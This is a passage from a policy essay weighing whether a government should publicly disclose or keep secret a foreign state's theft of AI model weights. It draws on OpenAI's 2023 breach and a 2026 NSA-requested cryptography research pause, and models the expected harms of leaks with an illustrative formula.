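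Silence about the theft is more likely to limit retaliation than to slow AI development. It can protect leaders from public pressure to escalate further than they want, but leaders who know of the theft still have their own reasons to hurry, as Truman did when he secretly approved preparations for producing hydrogen bombs.

### What the thief gains while the victim waits

American pilots in Korea could shoot at Soviet pilots without revealing that the pilots were Soviet. Keeping the secret did little to hinder the American war effort, and both sides continued to suffer losses. A theft of weights is more one-sided. The thief can use the model every day, while the victim would gain less from stealing the thief's models in return, since they are probably less advanced.

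If the stolen model made the thief's AI research 50% faster, the thief would do in three months what would otherwise have taken four and a half, a gain of six weeks. After a year it would have gained six months, if the model stayed useful that long. The thief could also use the results to build better models of its own, so the gains might last after the stolen model was out of date.

These gains count against silence only if a public announcement would reduce them. An announcement could help the United States win allies' support for stricter chip controls, or persuade Congress to pay for better enforcement. Either could limit how widely the thief used the model, though the thief could still run its copy. Washington can do some of this without mentioning a theft, because it already restricts chips for other reasons. Silence is most harmful when the useful measures need votes or foreign cooperation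 that officials can't get without explaining why.

### Does silence invite more thefts?

Carson accepts that silence might lead to more secret interventions, because a state that expects its rival to keep quiet takes less risk by intervening. Silence could encourage theft in the same way. An intelligence service that stole one model's weights and heard nothing about it would have good reason to try again.

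The victim can still punish the theft in other ways, and exposure alone seems to be a weak deterrent, as Moonshot's continued copying suggests. A private warning backed by a penalty could therefore deter China more than a public accusation without one, though the same is not true of other states.

A victim could also tell Beijing that it will stay silent as long as China doesn't steal another model, release the stolen one, or use it to attack hospitals or power grids. This resembles the understanding in the Korean War, where the Soviets could expect worse consequences if they flew too far south.

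The United States would also struggle to check some of these conditions. It would probably notice if China released the model, and it might be able to trace a major cyberattack to the model. It would be much less likely to find out whether Chinese researchers were using the model to build a better one, which is the use that matters most for the race.

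## Keeping the theft quiet at home: time gained, leaks and partial disclosure

China may be willing to keep quiet about a theft, but the US government would also have to keep it from its own legislators, voters and press. Secrecy would give officials time to work without public pressure. The value of that time depends on how they use it and how long the secret lasts. Two recent cases at AI companies, neither a state theft of weights, suggest that such a secret can last from a few weeks to more than a year.

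### What officials could do with the time

Investigators need to find out which model the intruder copied, whether the copy is complete and whether the intruder is still in the network. Secrecy is essential while the intruder is inside, because an announcement would lead them to hide or to take what they can before losing access. Once the company has shut them out, investigators need only a short delay before the announcement, so that nobody pushes them into naming the wrong model or the wrong state.

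Other developers also need a warning and time to close the same security gap before copycats hear of it, and a few weeks may be enough. Isolated data centers take years to build, so officials can't use them as a reason to delay disclosure.

Allies are more likely to support an accusation if they see the evidence before the public does. At least seven countries issued statements when the United States charged the APT10 hackers in 2018, and that sort of coordination takes preparation. The secrecy can be temporary, but each ally told is another possible source of a leak.

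The response needs secrecy only in some cases. If Chinese companies knew that tighter chip controls were coming, they could stockpile chips, so officials would have to hide the plan until the controls took effect. Sabotage, or spying on the thief, needs secrecy for as long as it continues. Ordinary sanctions and indictments take preparation, but officials can do much of it in public. The United States took four months to respond after the SolarWinds hack became public.

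Most of the useful work therefore takes weeks or a few months. Officials can also waste that time. In the hydrogen bomb debate, for example, secrecy kept the best-informed critics from developing an alternative.

### How OpenAI kept a breach quiet for more than a year

In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details about the design of its AI. The hacker did not reach the systems where the company builds and houses its models, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI's Internal AI Details Stolen in 2023 Breach, NYT Reports* (2024). Executives told the staff and the board in April. They decided not to tell the public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners.

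OpenAI didn't tell the FBI either. Fortune (2024) reports that the hacker was not thought to have ties to a foreign government, and Digital Trends' *OpenAI never disclosed that hackers cracked its internal messaging system* adds that the company saw no threat to national security. The public learned of the breach on July 4, 2024, when The New York Times reported it. According to Fox Business' *Hacker accessed OpenAI's internal AI details in 2023 breach*, the Times cited two people familiar with the incident.

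OpenAI's breach stayed secret for almost 15 months even though the entire staff had heard about it, probably in part because the loss was fairly small and had no visible consequences. But people who think a secret is covering up a weakness have a reason to talk about it. GZERO Media's *Oh BTW, OpenAI got hacked and didn't tell us* reports that some employees were unhappy because they worried that if a private individual could get in, a foreign adversary could too. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who then worked at OpenAI, wrote to the board about security after the breach.

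GZERO Media and Digital Trends both ran headlines about OpenAI's silence. By then the breach was more than a year old and hadn't reached the models, so the concealment was a large part of the news.

### How the cryptography secret came out

In 2026, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet. The companies told the US government, and the NSA asked them to pause this research. Officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the work, VandeHei reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026).

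The story then came out in pieces, some through announcements and some through leaks:

| Date | What the public learned | How |
|---|---|---|
| November 30 | OpenAI had paused some cryptography research | Report in The Information |
| December 2 | AI companies had made discoveries that affected some encryption in use | NSA announcement |
| December 3 | The NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause | Report in The New York Times |
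| December 5 | The two companies had found mathematical weaknesses that posed no immediate threat | Joint statement |
| December 6 | Google had paused too, and the NSA was considering lasting restrictions | Report by Reuters |

VandeHei says the talks between the companies and the government began in the summer and stayed secret for months. The pauses became public sooner. Anthropic's began in October, according to the Reuters report republished in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), so it stayed secret for two months at most. OpenAI's chief research officer told researchers in mid-November to stop using the company's AI on problems that could break encryption, according to Faisal's *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (2026), and The Information reported the pause about two weeks later.

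The difference probably arises because officials and executives can talk for months without anyone noticing, while telling researchers to stop their work affects many people and annoys some of them. Geo News reports that the pause frustrated AI researchers and cryptographers. A theft of weights would also lead to measures that staff notice, such as new limits on who can use a model and sudden interviews with investigators, so it would probably leak more like the pause than like OpenAI's 2023 breach.

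We can't estimate a reliable leak rate from these cases, because secrets that never came out are missing from the record. Some secrets seem to last. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several AI models, and that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew. The US government also kept Venona secret for decades.

The partial announcement on December 2 caused confusion. PBS News' *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026) quotes the NSA as citing "recent discoveries that impact the security" of some systems. The agency called for an immediate move to newer encryption, but the same day it and two other government offices said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". There were already rumors that AI was close to solving P versus NP, a mathematical problem with implications for encryption. *The world is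 not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that even security experts struggled to tell how serious the danger was. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell below $52,000 that week.

One of the more reassuring details was leaked. Faisal notes that two people familiar with the findings told the Financial Times that the findings did not compromise RSA-2048, a standard that protects websites and online banking. The government and the companies did not coordinate their statements until December 5, after three days of speculation.

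Secrecy was also better justified here than it would be after a theft, because publishing the methods could have helped attackers who didn't yet have them, whereas a state that has stolen a model already has it.

### When is the risk of a leak too high?

A simple calculation shows how the chance of a leak should affect the decision. Let *Q* be the harm if the theft stays quiet, *R* the harm if the government reveals it now, and *L* the harm if it leaks later. All three leave out the damage that the theft does in any case. If the chance of a leak is *p*, the expected harm from silence is

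(1 − *p*) × *Q* + *p* × *L*

Silence is better when this is less than *R*, which means when

*p* < (*R* − *Q*) / (*L* − *Q*)

Suppose *Q* is 2, *R* is 5 and *L* is 9. The limit is then 3/7, or about 43%. If officials think the secret has a 30% chance of leaking, silence has an expected harm of 4.1, so it is better than revealing the theft. At 60%, silence has an expected harm of 6.2 and is worse. These values are illustrative, since nobody has measured any of them.

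*Q* is above zero because silence does harm even when it works. The thief may think nobody noticed and come back, other developers may leave the same gap open, and Congress can't vote for measures whose purpose it doesn't know. Confidential warnings to developers and a private signal to the thief both lower *Q*. If silence blocked a useful measure and raised *Q* to 3, the limit would fall to 33%.

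*R* is higher if the announcement exaggerates what the thief gained, if it comes just before an election or a summit, or if competing developers had no warning and respond by rushing. It is lower if the stolen model is old or the thief is short of chips. If *R* is 4, the limit falls to 29%, because there is less to gain from hiding the theft.

*L* grows with time and with every false denial. It would be especially high if someone used the stolen model to attack a hospital that a warning might have protected. It is lower if officials can show they told legislators and used the time well. With an *L* of 7, the limit rises to 60%.

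The chance of a leak also grows over time. Suppose the secret has to last a year, after which the model is too dated for the story to matter much. A 5% risk each month comes to 46% over the year, which is above the limit of 43%. If OpenAI's 15 months were typical, the monthly risk would be about one in 15 and the yearly risk about 56%. That estimate is probably too high for secrets in general, because it is based on one that did leak. But a theft of weights would interest reporters far more than a breached staff forum.

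Officials can also plan to announce the theft after a short delay. Suppose two months of preparation reduce the harm of an announcement from 5 to 4, and an early leak does a harm of 6, less than a late one because officials can credibly say they were still investigating. The expected harms are then:

| Monthly risk of a leak | Announce now | Announce after two months | Stay quiet for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
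| 2% | 5.0 | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| 5% | 5.0 | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| 10% | 5.0 | 4.4 | 7.0 |

The two-month delay is best in two of the three rows and close to the best in the other. Staying quiet for a year is much riskier, and officials would have to be confident that very few people will talk. The result for the short delay depends on officials using the two months to prepare. If they don't, the harm of an announcement stays at 5 and the delay only adds the risk of a leak.

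### Who pays for the silence?

The calculation uses one number for harm to the whole country, but the people who choose silence may count harm to themselves. An official who expects to leave office before the story breaks may care only half as much about *L*. In the example, that lowers *L* from 9 to 4.5, which is less than the harm of revealing the theft now. Silence then seems better to that official no matter how likely a leak is.

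Companies have a similar conflict of interest. OpenAI's reason for not disclosing a hack in 2023 was that the hacker took no customer data, but an AI developer's most important secrets may have nothing to do with customers. The company also decided on its own that the hacker wasn't working for a foreign state, and it didn't call the FBI, which could have checked that independently. Just Security objected that the public had to rely on Anthropic's own choice to withhold Mythos, because no regulator had the power to stop a wide release. A developer that alone knows of a theft has the same kind of discretion over whether to disclose it, and more reason to act in its own interest.

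The cryptography case was better in this respect, because the companies involved the government. Even so, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) wrote that they had reported the weaknesses "promptly" but would not publish exact discovery timelines. There may be a good security reason to withhold the dates, since they could help others judge how hard the discoveries were. But without them, outsiders can't check the companies' account.

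Keeping a theft secret also weakens legislative oversight, because legislators can't question a policy they don't know exists. VandeHei compares the NSA's hidden role in reviewing models to a "secret regulatory regime". He approves of the government's handling of the encryption findings, but says it isn't clear why the administration hides this regulation. According to Geo News, the NSA is now considering security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry and a first look at significant findings. Reuters couldn't determine whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. Secret measures adopted after a theft could become permanent before Congress had debated them.

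Arnold and Llerena make the related complaint that some state laws restrict agencies from sharing what they learn from incident reports about companies' internal use of AI, so the information may never reach anyone who can act on it. They also value public scrutiny. After the Hugging Face breach, people outside government, including employees of OpenAI and its competitors, quickly raised useful questions. Investigators who kept a weight theft secret would not get this help, though outsiders could contribute less if the important evidence was classified.

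Finally, the government may ask people to make sacrifices without telling them why. Anthropic lost nearly two months of work to the cryptography pause, according to one of Reuters' sources, who noted that by some estimates Chinese models are only 90 days behind. Some cryptographers from other countries could lose access to their own research if the government classifies it. Christopher Soghoian, a security expert, told Reuters that the NSA's effort would fail because foreign companies would do the same research. The government can't easily answer such critics while it is hiding the evidence.

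People will sometimes act on a warning without seeing all the evidence. Eight large technology companies backed the call for new encryption, and Cloudflare, which carries much of the internet's traffic, promised to move all its systems to it by 2027. But the NSA had told them roughly what the problem was, and the new encryption was a sensible precaution anyway. Voters who didn't know about the theft would have less reason to accept higher prices or new vetting rules.

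The case also includes evidence for quiet handling. Reuters' sources say OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all paused a line of research at the NSA's request, so a private request may have slowed three competitors without public pressure. VandeHei is less sure that all of them complied. The pause covered only one narrow field, so it doesn't show that they would slow their main work after a theft, when they would be more afraid of falling behind.

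### Between silence and full disclosure

**Briefing selected legislators.** The president could tell the eight congressional leaders who already receive briefings on the most sensitive covert actions. This gives Congress some oversight and makes a later charge of concealment less damaging, but it also adds people who might talk, as Senator Johnson did on television in 1949. In the example, a briefing that lowers *L* from 9 to 7 is worthwhile unless it raises the chance of a leak by more than two-fifths, for instance from 30% to over 42%. A briefing is a poor way to get a law passed, because legislators who have to keep the secret can't use it to persuade their colleagues.

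**Revealing the theft without naming a state** warns other developers and the public while leaving room for private talks. The government did much the same after the 2015 theft of federal personnel records. But reporters would suspect China within hours, and officials would have to keep declining to confirm it. The confusion over encryption suggests that officials should be vague only about the culprit. They should say plainly that the thief took a model's weights, how capable the model is and how far a shortage of chips limits its use, so that people don't imagine something worse.

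**Delaying disclosure until a fixed date.** When quick reporting would get in the way of fixing the problem, Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple notice first and a fuller report later. They mean reports to the government, but the public could get the fuller version too. Setting the date for the fuller report at the start, and telling a few legislators, would make it harder for officials to keep extending a delay that protects them. Officials would still need a statement ready from the first day in case of a leak. The NSA issued its encryption warning sooner than even the companies had expected, according to VandeHei, and the first coordinated explanation came three days later.

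Announcing the theft together with a settled response gives legislators and reporters a policy to debate as well as a loss, and it lets allies speak publicly on the same day. It can also tempt officials to wait for a perfect plan while the risk of a leak grows. If the response is a promise to build the next model faster, the announcement would cause the rush that the delay was supposed to prevent.
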